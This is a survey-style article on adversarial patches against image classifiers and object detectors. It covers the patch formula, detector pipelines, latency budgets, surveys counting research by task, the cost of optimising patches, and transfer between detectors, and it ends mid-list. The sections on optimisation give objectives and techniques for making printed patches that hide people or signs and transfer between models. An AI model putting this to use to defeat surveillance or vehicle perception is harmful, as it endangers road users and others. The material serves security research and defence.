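# Adversarial patches in object detection: why research concentrates there, and the limits of scale and real time

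## What an adversarial patch is, how a detector works, and what counts as real time

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, printed or shown on a screen, that causes a computer-vision model to make mistakes whenever the pattern is in view. An attacker computes the pattern in advance, using the model itself or a similar one, and then sticks it to a sign, a wall or a shirt. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which give a whole picture one label, and object detectors, which draw a box around each person, car or sign and label every box. Cars and surveillance systems run detectors on live video, so a defence has to be fast as well as accurate, and it may have to cover many cameras. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) lists scalability and real-time capability among the field's open challenges, though both terms are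 vague without numbers.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) introduced the printed patch in *Adversarial Patch*. They photographed a banana on a table, and VGG16, a widely used classifier, labelled the image "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker beside the banana, the same network labelled the image "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had optimised the sticker over many images, positions, sizes and rotations to make it universal, meaning that an attacker did not need to know the scene beforehand.

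### The patch as a formula

A patched image has a compact description:

x' = (1 − p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ δ

Here x is the clean image, a grid of pixel values in three colour channels. The mask p is a grid of zeros and ones with the same width and height. The pattern is δ, the sign ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel, and x' is the image that reaches the model. Each pixel keeps its value from x where p is 0 and takes its value from δ where p is 1, so the pattern completely hides what is under it, as a real sticker would. Sharma and colleagues call the mask p the "adversarial patch", but it is more convenient to use the term for the visible pattern, which is the part of δ inside the mask.

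The patched region can be small. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) replaced a square of 42 by 42 pixels, just under 2% of the area, in images of 299 by 299 pixels. They put the square near a corner to keep it off the main object.

Most earlier attacks on vision models changed the whole image slightly. They set x' = x + δ, with a limit ε on how far δ may move any pixel, for instance 8 brightness levels out of 255. A patch attack changes only the few pixels inside the mask but can give them any value, so defences cannot rely on a small ε. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes digital attacks, which change pixels after the camera has formed the image, from physical ones, which act before it. Faint noise over a whole scene is hard for a camera to capture, and according to *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018), a paper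 on an early patch defence, it loses its effect when the angle or the lighting changes. Whole-image noise therefore generally requires access to the pixel stream. A printed patch needs no such access because the camera can capture it, though people can also see it, which is a drawback for the attacker.

### One frame through a detector

The software first fits each camera frame to the size that the network expects. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 11 defences, resized or padded its images to 416 by 416 pixels. Fitted to that square without distortion, a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels shrinks to 416 by 234 plus padding, and a patch 100 pixels wide shrinks to about 22. This can erase detail that the attacker optimised, which is presumably part of the reason why printed patches weaken with distance. In the 540 phone-camera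 frames that Zheng and colleagues took, detection accuracy rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew to 9 metres.

A neural network then turns the pixels into grids of features. Each feature depends on a limited area of the image, its receptive field, which in a deep network can be much larger than any one object. A patch can therefore disturb the features of something next to it. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) cites published results in which DPatch, a 2018 attack with a patch of 40 by 40 pixels, reduced detection accuracy on a standard test set from 65.7% to zero. In the targeted version, the detector reported the patch and nothing else. Brown and colleagues had instead expected a detector to report a toaster patch as a toaster and handle the rest of the image normally.

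The detector uses the features to compute a large number of candidate boxes. Each box has four numbers for its position and size, a confidence score for each class and, in some models, an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*).

Several candidate boxes usually cover the same person, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. It first deletes every box whose score is below a confidence threshold. It then compares the remaining boxes of each class in pairs by their intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. If the IoU exceeds a second threshold, NMS deletes the box with the lower score. The detector outputs the boxes that remain.

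The time NMS takes depends on how many boxes enter it. Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection*, timed the main NMS routine for the detector YOLOv8 on an Nvidia T4, a modest data-centre GPU. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.001 to 0.05 let fewer boxes through and cut the time from 2.36 ms to 1.06 ms, but average precision fell from 52.9 to 51.2. An attacker who greatly increases the number of boxes entering NMS can slow the whole detector.

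Hiding and appearing attacks both change the pixels a detector receives in order to move confidence scores across its threshold. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) explain in *Seeing isn't Believing* that a hiding attack must push either the box confidence or the probability of the object's class below the threshold. It has to do this for every candidate box on the object, because one box left above the threshold is enough for a detection. An appearing attack needs only one false box above the threshold, but it is still physically difficult because the patch has to pass for an object both from far away and from close up. The same group therefore nested two patterns inside each other, one for each range. They also point out that fooling one or two frames of a video achieves little, so the patch has to work on most frames as distance, angle and light change.

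Detectors differ in how they produce candidate boxes. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain something, then classifies and refines each one, which is accurate but slow. One-stage detectors, such as SSD and most of the YOLO family, predict boxes and classes over the whole feature grid in one pass. Transformer detectors descended from DETR predict a fixed-size set of boxes and are trained to give each object one box, so they need no NMS. The more recent YOLOv10 and YOLO26 have also dropped the separate NMS stage. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.7 to 11.8 ms per image on a T4, depending on model size.

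### What the attacker knows, and how to score the result

A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute exactly how each patch pixel affects each score. A black-box attacker has neither, and a grey-box attacker has only some of this information, such as the architecture but not the parameters. A black-box attacker can optimise the patch on substitute models and hope it transfers to the target. Brown and colleagues tested such transfer by training a patch on four classifiers and trying it on a fifth. The attacker can also query the target and use its outputs to improve the patch. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* reports 77.5% success for PatchBandit, a method that uses only the detector's scores, with patches that cover a median 8.3% of their reference area.

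An adaptive attacker knows both the detector and the defence, and designs the patch to defeat both. (In the title of the PatchBandit paper, "adaptive" means that the patches adapt their size.) A test can be white-box with respect to the detector even if the attacker doesn't know about the filter in front of it, and such tests overstate how well the defence works. Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences.

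The usual accuracy measure is AP@0.5, which counts a predicted box as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. This is fairly lenient, since a square box shifted sideways by a third of its width still has an IoU of 0.5. Average precision then combines the share of reported boxes that are correct and the share of real objects found, over all confidence levels. Many detector papers instead report mAP, which Nguyen and colleagues define as the average over several IoU thresholds. mAP is stricter, so the two numbers should not be compared.

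AP@0.5 under attack also shows that a detector's family is a poor guide to how well it will resist patches. With no defence in place, AP@0.5 for people across the hiding attacks in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues was 46.37 for Faster R-CNN, 28.4 for YOLOv3 and 4.56 for Deformable DETR, a transformer. But *DisPatch* (2025), a paper on a diffusion-based defence, reports that the original DETR held up better than both YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. Both results can be right, because the studies used different transformers and different sets of attacks.

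Attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attack achieves its goal, and it depends heavily on what counts as success. In tests by Karmon and colleagues, adversarial noise made the classifier report the attacker's chosen class with at least 90% confidence in 79% of trials. Dropping the confidence requirement raised the rate to 91%, and counting any wrong label raised it to 98%. For hiding attacks, success can likewise mean removing one person's box or removing every box in the image.

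Clean performance is a detector's accuracy on images that contain no patch. It matters because nearly all frames in ordinary use are clean. A defence that blanks out suspicious textures can reduce clean performance, because it will sometimes blank out something harmless, such as a striped shirt.

### Latency, throughput and the frame budget

Latency is the time from a frame's arrival to its result. Throughput is the number of frames processed per second. The frame budget is the time available for each frame if the system is to keep up with the camera, which is 33.3 ms at 30 frames per second. On the same T4, the largest YOLO26 model would leave about 21 ms of that budget for a defence, and the smallest about 31 ms.

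Real systems have less time to spare than this suggests, because published timings omit some delays. Zhao, Lv and colleagues criticised YOLO papers for typically omitting NMS, and their own benchmark includes NMS but excludes input, output and memory copying. *GTR* (2026), a paper on efficient networks for detection and related tasks, includes NMS for several YOLO models but counts only the network's forward pass for DETR-style ones. It compares median times on an otherwise idle GPU. Medians are fair for ranking models, but a car also has to cope with the slowest frames.

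The speed that counts as real time depends on the task. Nguyen and colleagues cite at least 10 frames per second for traffic monitoring, which allows at most 100 ms per frame, and 2 to 3 frames per second for watching people walk through an area, which allows roughly 330 to 500 ms. The same defence can therefore be fast enough for watching pedestrians but too slow for monitoring traffic.

A system that works as a pipeline can have high throughput and high latency at the same time. Suppose a defended detector has three stages: find the patch, paint over it, and run the detector. Each stage takes 30 ms and has its own processor, and the camera records 30 frames per second. The first frame arrives at 0 ms and its result appears at 90 ms. The second arrives at 33.3 ms, when the first processor is already free, and its result appears at 123.3 ms. A result comes out every 33.3 ms and no queue forms,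 so the system keeps up with the camera. But every result is 90 ms old, and a car at 60 km/h travels 1.5 metres in that time.

If one processor does the same 90 ms of work one frame at a time, throughput falls to 11 frames per second. The system must then skip about two frames in three or let frames queue, in which case a frame that arrives ten seconds into the video waits another 17 seconds for its result. Processing frames in batches also adds a delay, though a shorter one. In a batch of eight from one camera, the first frame waits 233 ms for the last one before any work starts. A claim of real-time operation should therefore state both latency and throughput, along with the hardware.

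### What "scale" can refer to

"Scale" has at least five meanings in this field, and a method can scale well in one sense and badly in another. Sharma and colleagues, for example, discuss whether defences scale to larger images and to larger patches.

Scale most literally means image size. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of pixels and roughly quadruples the work of a convolutional network. For a transformer that compares every position with every other, the work grows about sixteenfold. The number of patches matters mostly for defences that account for where a patch could be. With 100 possible positions, there are 100 cases for one patch and 4,950 for a pair. Certified defences, which come with a proof, generally fix the size and number of patches in advance.

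A third meaning of scale is the number of models and scenes on which a single patch, or a single defence, works. The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues is large in this sense, with 94 patches, 11 detectors and 94,000 images, though every image is 416 pixels square. Training happens before deployment, so it doesn't reduce the time available to process each frame, but it can still require a lot of computation. Jocher and colleagues put standard YOLO training, without patches, at roughly 600 passes over the data.

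The hardware required also depends on the number of cameras. One hundred cameras at 30 frames per second produce 3,000 frames every second. The mid-sized transformer detector of Zhao, Lv and colleagues processes 108 frames per second on a T4, so 28 of these GPUs would be enough. The three-stage system described above needs three processors per camera, or 300 in total. The added hardware restores the throughput, but each result still arrives 90 ms after its frame.

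## Why most patch research concerns classification and object detection

Sharma and colleagues wrote in the conclusion of their 2022 survey that most publications "still remain in the classification and object detection fields". They contrasted this with open challenges that included scalability and real-time capability. They did not count the papers, but their tables support the statement. Of the 25 attack papers listed, 7 concern classifiers, 13 concern detectors and 5 concern all other vision tasks, so classification and detection make up 80%.

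The defences in the same survey are even more concentrated, mostly on classification. Researchers tested 16 of the 20 listed defences on classifiers alone. Tests of two others included a detector, one defence protected segmentation (giving every pixel of an image a class, such as road or sky), and one protected a network that controls a vehicle. By 2022, researchers were attacking detectors more often than classifiers but building most of their defences for classifiers.

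### Counts by task since 2022

Two surveys label or group their entries clearly enough to count them by task, though neither gives the totals. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists 65 physical attacks of every kind, including projected light and printed clothing. *From Vulnerability to Robustness* (Liu and Xu, 2025) covers only patches.

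| Survey | Attacks listed | Classification | Detection | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 25 patch attacks | 7 | 13 | 5 |
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | 65 physical attacks | 24 | 39 | 2 |
| Liu and Xu | 38 patch attacks | 9 | 25 | 4, plus a separate list |

Chattopadhyay and colleagues chose to write about classification and detection, so their list doesn't measure how much work exists on other tasks. Of the two attacks outside those categories, one targets a steering model and the other targets both classification and detection. They also define detection broadly, counting seven attacks on traffic signs. One of these is RP2, which used stickers on real signs to fool a classifier. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, puts RP2 under classification. Moving all seven to classification would raise its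 count from 24 to 31 and lower detection's from 39 to 32. The two tasks together dominate the list either way.

Lists of patch attacks suggest that detection is studied more than classification. Liu and Xu discuss 29 attacks under detection, but four of these target image captioning, video recognition or face recognition. The remaining 25 are still nearly three times the number they discuss for classification, yet they call classification the most studied scenario. Nguyen and colleagues also describe attacks on classifiers as extensively covered. All 11 surveys that Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared, including their own, cover classification, while only two cover detection. These statements are probably right about adversarial attacks in general, many of which add noise to the whole image instead of using a patch.

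Wei and colleagues, whose survey now extends to 2025, sort attacks by application instead. Their table for self-driving contains 34 attacks: 9 on traffic signs, 2 on traffic lights, 7 on vehicle detection, 2 on lane lines, 3 on depth estimation and 11 on LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. The LiDAR attacks use lasers, false signals or 3D-printed objects, so they have little to do with patches. Without them, signs, lights and vehicles make up 18 of 23 attacks, or 78%, close to the share in the 2022 survey. But Wei and colleagues used search terms such as "object detection", "face recognition" and "monocular depth estimation", and none for segmentation, tracking or optical flow, so their search would tend to miss papers on those tasks.

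Other surveys group the tasks differently. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) collected 69 papers and listed image recognition and object detection as the two most common tasks, but it counted tracking and segmentation as detection. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) lists three main tasks, adding re-identification, which means recognising the same person or vehicle in images from different cameras. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri made the most systematic count in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* (2025), screening 1,041 records and keeping 237 papers. They sorted these into 115 on defences, 68 on attacks, 10 on datasets and 44 on other matters, but did not break them down by vision task. None of these surveys gives a full count of patch papers by task, so "about four in five" is only a reasonable estimate for the surveyed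 attacks.

The 2022 statement about tasks still roughly describes the typical paper in 2026. The table of representative attacks in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* uses only two task labels, classification and detection. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) argues that a patch fooling a detector in one colour image no longer represents the field, because research has spread to tracking, infrared cameras, clothing and attacks that an attacker can switch on. But much of this newer work still attacks detectors, with another sensor or over a longer stretch of time.

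Sharma and colleagues supported the complaint about real-time capability by citing two methods for detecting patched images whose inventors had not addressed the delay that the extra step adds. Three years later, Liu and Xu still listed scalability as an open problem and criticised defences that need retraining from scratch or take too long per image. Researchers now ask about speed more often. For example, Lopez Pellicer and colleagues scored 30 defences on four criteria, including real-time capability.

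### From classifier stickers to person detectors

The first patches attacked classifiers, and much of the later work modified those attacks. Brown and colleagues thought their toaster sticker worked because it was the most salient thing in the picture, so the network's output depended on the sticker rather than the banana. Karmon and colleagues tested this explanation with LaVAN, a much smaller patch. They traced which pixels most influenced the network's output and found that LaVAN changed the classification even though it was not among the salient parts of the image. According to Sharma and colleagues, LaVAN was not robust to rotation or changes of position, and its inventors did not demonstrate it physically.

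In 2018, DPatch extended Brown and colleagues' idea to the object detectors YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN. Its inventors optimised the patch against both the position of the boxes and the class of the objects in them. A patch they trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, also worked on Pascal VOC, an older and smaller collection. Later papers sometimes get this history wrong. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), for example, incorrectly credits Brown and colleagues with fooling object detectors.

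In 2019, Lee and Kolter pointed out a serious flaw in DPatch. Its optimisation did not keep pixel values within the range an image can hold, so the result was not a displayable picture. The fall in detection accuracy from 65.7% to zero is therefore weak evidence of what a printed DPatch could have done. Lee and Kolter forced the values into range and optimised a patch that made YOLOv3 miss almost every object in view, including objects far from the patch. They measured the effect on COCO and also showed it live with a webcam.

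Song and colleagues adapted RP2, the sticker attack on sign classifiers, to detectors. Sharma and colleagues regard this as the first physical patch attack on a detector. The attack targeted stop signs, which are convenient because they are flat and all look the same.

In *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras* (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé targeted the detection of people. People differ in height, clothing and posture, so one patch has to work on objects that look quite different from each other. The patch lowered YOLOv2's objectness score, so it didn't have to make the detector classify a person as something else. It worked well in practice, but only in a suitable position on the body, and it transferred poorly to other detector architectures. Liu and Xu report that Tang and colleagues later found objectness scores a more effective target than class scores in aerial images too.

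Many researchers have worked on hiding people from object detectors. Of the 39 detection attacks that Chattopadhyay and colleagues list, 16 try to do this, 11 with ordinary cameras and 5 with infrared ones.

### Why a classifier patch usually fails on a detector

Someone who already has a patch for classifiers might hope to reuse it on a detector. Sharma and colleagues report that this usually fails, and the reason lies in what each attacker optimises. For a classifier the goal is

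δ* = argmax E[ log P(y | A(δ, x, l, t)) ]

where δ is the pattern, x a training image, l a random location, t a random change such as rotation or scaling, and y the label that the attacker wants. The function A applies t to the pattern and pastes it into x at l. E takes the average over all these random choices, and the attacker looks for the pattern with the highest average log-probability of y.

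A patch can easily fool a classifier because the classifier gives a single answer, and raising one class's score lowers the probability of every other class. The network gives each class a raw score z, then computes its probability by dividing e^z by the sum of e^z over all classes. Suppose the banana has a score of 10 and the toaster a score of 2, with all other classes negligible. The banana's probability is then 99.97%. If a sticker raises the toaster's score to 15, the banana's probability drops to 0.7% even though its score is still 10, so the attacker doesn't need to make the banana look less like a banana.

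A detector given the same picture produces candidate boxes for the banana and others for the sticker beside it, each with its own scores. A stronger toaster signal may well add a toaster box, but it does little to remove the banana boxes. A patch can disturb boxes some distance away, as DPatch did, but the attacker has to optimise for that effect.

Hiding an object is harder because several boxes usually cover it. Imagine a person with 20 candidate boxes and a patch with a 90% chance of suppressing any one of them. If the boxes behaved independently, the patch would suppress all 20 only 12% of the time. Real boxes on the same person share many features and tend to fail together, so the attacker's chances are better than this, but the patch still has to deal with the strongest box as well as the average one. A suitable goal is therefore

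δ* = argmin E[ max s_i(A(δ, x, l, t)) ]

where s_i is the score of candidate box i on the target object. The attacker looks for the pattern whose strongest remaining box is, on average, as weak as possible. This takes little extra code, but it rewards a very different pattern from one that looks like a toaster.

So the obstacle seems to be the goal of the optimisation, not the patches themselves. TPatch, a 2023 attack triggered by sound aimed at the camera, is consistent with this. Liu and Xu note that it was tested on three detectors and eight classifiers, so one method of making patches can serve both tasks.

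### What explains the concentration

The best-documented cause is that researchers build new attacks from existing ones. DPatch extended the patch of Brown and colleagues, the detector version of RP2 extended the classifier version, and AP-GAN, an attack on image search, resembled PS-GAN, an earlier attack on classifiers. A research group that starts from an existing attack already has a working optimisation method and a result to improve on. It can also reuse the models and test images if it stays with the same task.

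Shared datasets explain the work on classifiers well. All seven classification attacks in the survey by Sharma and colleagues used ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, and so did 12 of the 20 defences. Detection research had no similar standard dataset. The 13 detection attacks used Pascal VOC, COCO, aerial photographs, driving scenes and, in two cases, the researchers' own images. The choice of dataset did clearly shape one detection study, by Thys and colleagues, who tested on INRIA, a collection of pedestrian photographs, because the people in COCO and Pascal VOC varied too much to place the patch consistently. APRICOT, a public collection of photographs that show printed patches in real scenes, appeared only after these early attacks, so it cannot have drawn the first researchers to detection. It may have kept people working on the subject, but that is a guess.

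Public models were clearly useful, since all 13 detection attacks in the same survey targeted some version of YOLO and 8 also targeted Faster R-CNN. But other tasks, including segmentation, had public models too. Mirsky's 2021 segmentation attack, IPatch, used 37 models built from eight feature extractors and five segmentation designs, so a lack of models does not explain why there were so few attacks on segmentation.

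Simpler loss functions, the formulas that an attacker minimises, seem unlikely to have kept researchers on classification and detection for long. A single class probability is about as simple as a target can get, which probably helped in 2017. But an attack on segmentation can simply add up the errors over the pixels, and Mirsky reused his training framework for an object detector.

Ease of comparing results does not seem to explain why early patch research focused on classification and object detection. Classification accuracy and average precision are familiar measures, but segmentation and depth estimation have standard measures too. Even with familiar measures, patch experiments have been hard to compare. Liu and Xu complain that many studies have no public code or standard settings, which makes a fair comparison difficult. Detector defences had no common test conditions until the benchmark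 by Zheng and colleagues in 2025.

Obvious physical threats explain the focus better, at least for detection. Researchers often justify their attacks by citing missed stop signs and intruders who slip past a surveillance camera, and Wei and colleagues base their taxonomy on safety-critical uses. Two of the detection attacks in the 2022 survey try to hide objects from aerial cameras. This motive is much weaker for ImageNet classifiers, because few people would gain from having a banana labelled as a toaster. It also doesn't explain why researchers chose detection over depth estimation or segmentation, which a self-driving car may also rely on. The threat didn't always lead to physical tests either. In the tables of Sharma and colleagues, only 6 of the 13 detection attacks have a physical demonstration, compared with 4 of the 7 classification attacks.

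Patch defences may be more common for classifiers partly because robustness is easier to prove for a classifier, which has only one answer to protect. Certified defences began with classifiers, and DetectorGuard later provided the first certified guarantee for detectors against hiding attacks. Ease of certification has no bearing on attacks, because an attacker doesn't need a proof.

A final possible reason is funding. In 2019 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced GARD, a programme on defending machine learning against deception. The first patches for classifiers and detectors already existed, so GARD cannot have caused the initial choice of tasks. It could have reinforced that choice by paying for defences and test data, but this is an inference, and testing it would require counting patch papers by both funder and task.

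Reuse and ready-made test data seem to explain why patch research started with classification, and physical threats seem to explain why so many attackers moved on to detection. It is less clear why comparatively few moved beyond detection. The surveys may undercount them because of their search and sorting methods, and segmentation, at least, may also be a harder target.

### Patches against other tasks

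Nesti and colleagues provide the best evidence that segmentation is harder. They attacked four segmentation networks (DDRNet, BiSeNet, ICNet and PSPNet) in three settings: photographs from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes; the driving simulator CARLA; and the real world. They compared patches trained for changes such as rotation and scale with patches trained without them. According to Sharma and colleagues' summary, the patches trained for these changes did better in the simulator and the real world, while the others did better on Cityscapes. That makes sense, because a fixed photograph never rotates or changes scale, and training a patch to handle such changes makes it somewhat less effective when they don't occur.

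The segmentation networks were harder to disrupt than classifiers and detectors. The patches lowered accuracy without corrupting the whole output. One likely reason is that a segmentation network labels every pixel, which means about 2.1 million labels for a 1,024-by-2,048-pixel Cityscapes photograph, while a classifier gives the whole image one label. A patch can therefore ruin the labels around it and leave most of the others unchanged.

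For comparison, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2021) built a patch to hide one class of object from detectors. Liu and Xu report that in digital tests, the detectors found only 11.02% of the target objects in the worst case, and the highest fooling rate was 81%. Nesti and colleagues did not easily produce this kind of failure, but the figures measure missed objects rather than mislabelled pixels, so they can't show how much harder segmentation is to attack.

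Mirsky's results are a reason not to treat segmentation as safe. His patch can change the label of a region elsewhere in the image, which matters when the target is out of reach, like the sky or a moving car. He tested it on CamVid, a set of driving images, but gave no physical demonstration. The two findings are compatible, since a patch may fail to corrupt a whole street scene and still change the one part the attacker cares about, at least in digital images. *The Unseen Adversaries* goes further than the segmentation results support when it says patches are effective for "almost every computer vision task".

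Depth estimation from a single picture has a more obvious weakness, because the picture contains no direct measurement of distance and the network has to rely on clues such as colour and how high an object appears in the frame. Yamanaka and colleagues (2020) exploited this with a patch that makes the network estimate the wrong distance for the area it covers, and they showed that the patch also works physically. Wei and colleagues list two later depth attacks, from 2022 and 2024. Three attacks in about four years is a small number, given that cars use distance to help determine when to brake.

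Optical flow, which estimates how each part of the image moves between two frames, has received even less attention. The 2022 survey includes only one patch attack on it, which covered seven flow methods and included a physical demonstration. Video recognition is harder to attack with patches because the attacker has to choose frames as well as pixels. Jiang and colleagues (2023) designed an attack that used only the model's final decision. It picked key frames by how much the picture changed over time, took the patch texture from other videos, and tried to shrink the patch as it went. According to Liu and Xu, it fooled models more often than earlier methods on two standard collections of action videos, and with fewer queries.

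Some attacks target object detectors that use infrared cameras instead of ordinary ones. Wei, Yu and Huang (2024) cut patches from heat-insulating material to alter how people and vehicles appear in infrared. Each patch took about half an hour to make, and the success rate exceeded 90% in physical tests at various angles, distances and poses. A defence that looks for odd colours or textures in ordinary video would not work against these patches.

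Models that combine vision with language are a newer target. Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked image captioning with a printed patch called CAPatch, which makes the system write an irrelevant sentence or leave out important words. It interferes with both the features the system extracts and the step that turns them into text. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues describe vision-language models for driving, such as DriveVLM, that feed into planning. Wei and colleagues now discuss physical attacks on robots and similar agents as a separate application, and *Safety in Embodied AI* warns that modern visual encoders, the networks that turn an image into features for other models, create new openings for attack. A patch that corrupted these features could in principle affect every model that uses them, including one that moves a robot arm. Experiments are needed to find out how often a printed patch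 would do this, and success rates against YOLO are a poor guide.

### Gaps that matter for speed and scale

A detector's score on single images is a poor guide to what happens over time. If a patch hides a pedestrian in one frame, a tracker may carry the person's last known position forward, and the car may still brake. If the patch works for two seconds, the tracker may drop the person. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* therefore recommends that attack papers report how long an effect persists, and that researchers hold defences to the same standard. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues also point out that perception errors pass into planning and control with little human oversight, and that static image benchmarks rarely capture the consequences.

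It is also unclear whether defences designed for one task would help with another. Many defences find a suspicious region and blank it out. This can suit a classifier, which needs only enough of the picture to recognise the main object. But a segmentation network has to label every pixel, including those under the blank, and a depth network has to estimate a distance for them. The same blank could therefore stop the attack and still leave a gap in the map of the road. Only one of the 20 defences in the 2022 survey by Sharma and colleagues was for segmentation, so there was little evidence on this question at the time.

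Whether one defence can protect several models directly affects computing time. Suppose a car has 33.3 ms to run detection, segmentation and depth estimation on each frame, and a defence takes 10 ms. If all three models can use the same cleaned image, the defence adds 10 ms per frame. If each model needs its own defence and the defences run one after another on the same processor, they take 30 ms, which leaves 3.3 ms for the three models themselves.

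## What a patch costs to make and how far one patch carries

A defence uses computing time on every frame, but an attacker does the computing once, before the patch goes up. How much this helps the attacker depends on how many frames and cameras one patch works on, how many detectors it fools besides those it was made for, and how much the light, angle and distance can vary before it fails.

### Optimising a patch

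For a hiding attack that has to survive printing, attackers usually add a smoothness penalty to the goal given earlier:

δ* = argmin { (1/N) Σᵢ E[ max sⱼ(A(δ, xᵢ, t)) ] + λ · TV(δ) }

Here, xᵢ is one of the N training images. The random change t now includes the patch's position as well as its size, angle and brightness. The index j now numbers the candidate boxes, and the other symbols mean the same as before.

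The new term, TV, is the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with brightness 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. λ sets how much this term counts. Printers and cameras blur fine detail, so a patch that relies on pixel-sized speckle loses much of its effect on paper, but too much smoothing removes the pattern that fools the detector. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, printed patches to hide cars from overhead cameras and settled on a moderate penalty. They also penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce.

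The software can't average over every possible position, angle and brightness, so it samples them at random, a technique called expectation over transformation. It pastes randomly altered copies of the patch into a few training images, runs the detector, and calculates how each patch pixel affects the highest remaining score. It shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers that score, then repeats with other images and new random changes. Engineers train neural networks in the same way, except that here the network stays fixed and the patch changes. One pass through all the training images is called an epoch.

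### What drives the cost

The computing time is roughly epochs × images × models attacked × time per image. The software usually draws one new set of random changes each time it processes an image, so a wider variety of changes doesn't make an epoch longer, though the patch may need more epochs of training.

Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, report that each patch took about 3.5 hours to make on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card. They optimised patches of 256 by 256 pixels against YOLOv10 for 150 epochs, using the INRIA pedestrian photographs. The INRIA training set has 614 images according to *T-SEA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), so the optimisation would process an image about 92,000 times, at 137 ms each. That is slow given that the largest YOLO26 model needs 11.8 ms per image on a weaker card. Computing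 the effect of each pixel takes longer than detection alone, but it shouldn't take ten times as long. Bayer, Becker and colleagues attribute the slowness to a technical limitation in their optimisation method, so a better implementation could probably make a patch in much less time.

The number of epochs and images also affects how long a patch takes to make. T-SEA allows up to 1,000 epochs, which would take 23 hours at the same speed. *IPG* (2025), a paper on generating patches efficiently, notes that using a whole dataset may raise the success rate but makes a single patch slow to produce. A handful of images may be enough when the target is a standard object. In *REAP*, a benchmark of road signs, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) used only five images to make a patch for each class of sign.

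A patch on clothing needs more elaborate training because fabric bends and folds. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed a pattern for clothes seen by high-mounted surveillance cameras. They trained it on ordinary photographs, individual 3D renderings of people in random poses, and rendered sequences of people moving, which are meant to make detection fail for many frames in a row. In physical tests, the detector's mean confidence fell from 84.3% to 39.4%. Whether that drop hides someone depends on the confidence threshold.

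A universal patch takes longer to compute than a patch for one image, but it saves time when used on enough frames. Suppose a patch for a single image also needs 150 steps at 137 ms each, or about 21 seconds. The universal patch takes 614 times as long, so it starts saving time after 614 frames, or about 20 seconds of video at 30 frames per second. A separate patch for each frame would be impractical in a physical attack anyway, because a printed patch can't be replaced 30 times a second.

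A patch made to work on many signs is weaker than one made for a single sign. Hingun and colleagues compared one patch per class of sign with a separate patch for each individual sign, on detectors hardened by training. Against Faster R-CNN, the shared patches succeeded 5.1% of the time and the individual ones 16.0%. An attacker targeting one particular stop sign can photograph it beforehand, and may therefore prefer to optimise the patch for that sign.

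### How well patches transfer between detectors

Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024), in *Network Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-Time Object Detection*, optimised ten patches against each of 28 real-time detectors and tested all 280 on every detector. Patches made with larger models usually transferred better than those made with smaller models of the same family. The best patches came from the larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models, which were also the hardest to fool. Patches made with the transformer RT-DETR or with YOLO-NAS transferred poorly. Patches from most other families worked better against YOLO-NAS than its own patches did, so access to the target model does not always help an attacker.

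The test favored the attacker in two ways. All 28 detectors were trained on the same dataset, COCO, so they probably had more in common with each other than with a randomly chosen target. The patches were also large, with sides three-quarters as long as the shorter side of the person's box. If the box is two and a half times as tall as it is wide, the patch covers 22.5% of it.

Covering part of a person makes detection harder even when the patch has no adversarial pattern. In the 2026 experiments by Bayer, Becker and colleagues, plain grey squares on about half the people lowered average precision from 0.59 to 0.52. The 2024 study found that detectors were especially sensitive to one shade of mid-grey, possibly because training software uses that shade to fill gaps between images. A transfer test therefore needs plain squares of the same size for comparison, or its results will overstate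 the pattern's effect.

An attacker can improve transfer by optimising against several detectors at once, but this multiplies the work and requires suitable models. T-SEA tries to get the same benefit from one detector by making small random changes during training, much as engineers do to stop a neural network from memorising its training data. It changes three things:

- The training images: the software crops, rotates and recolours them slightly, staying within what a camera might plausibly record.
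- The detector: many networks consist of blocks that each add a correction to their input. T-SEA randomly strengthens or weakens some of these corrections, so the patch faces a slightly different detector each time.
- The patch: the software covers a random square of it during training, so that the attack can't depend on one small detail.

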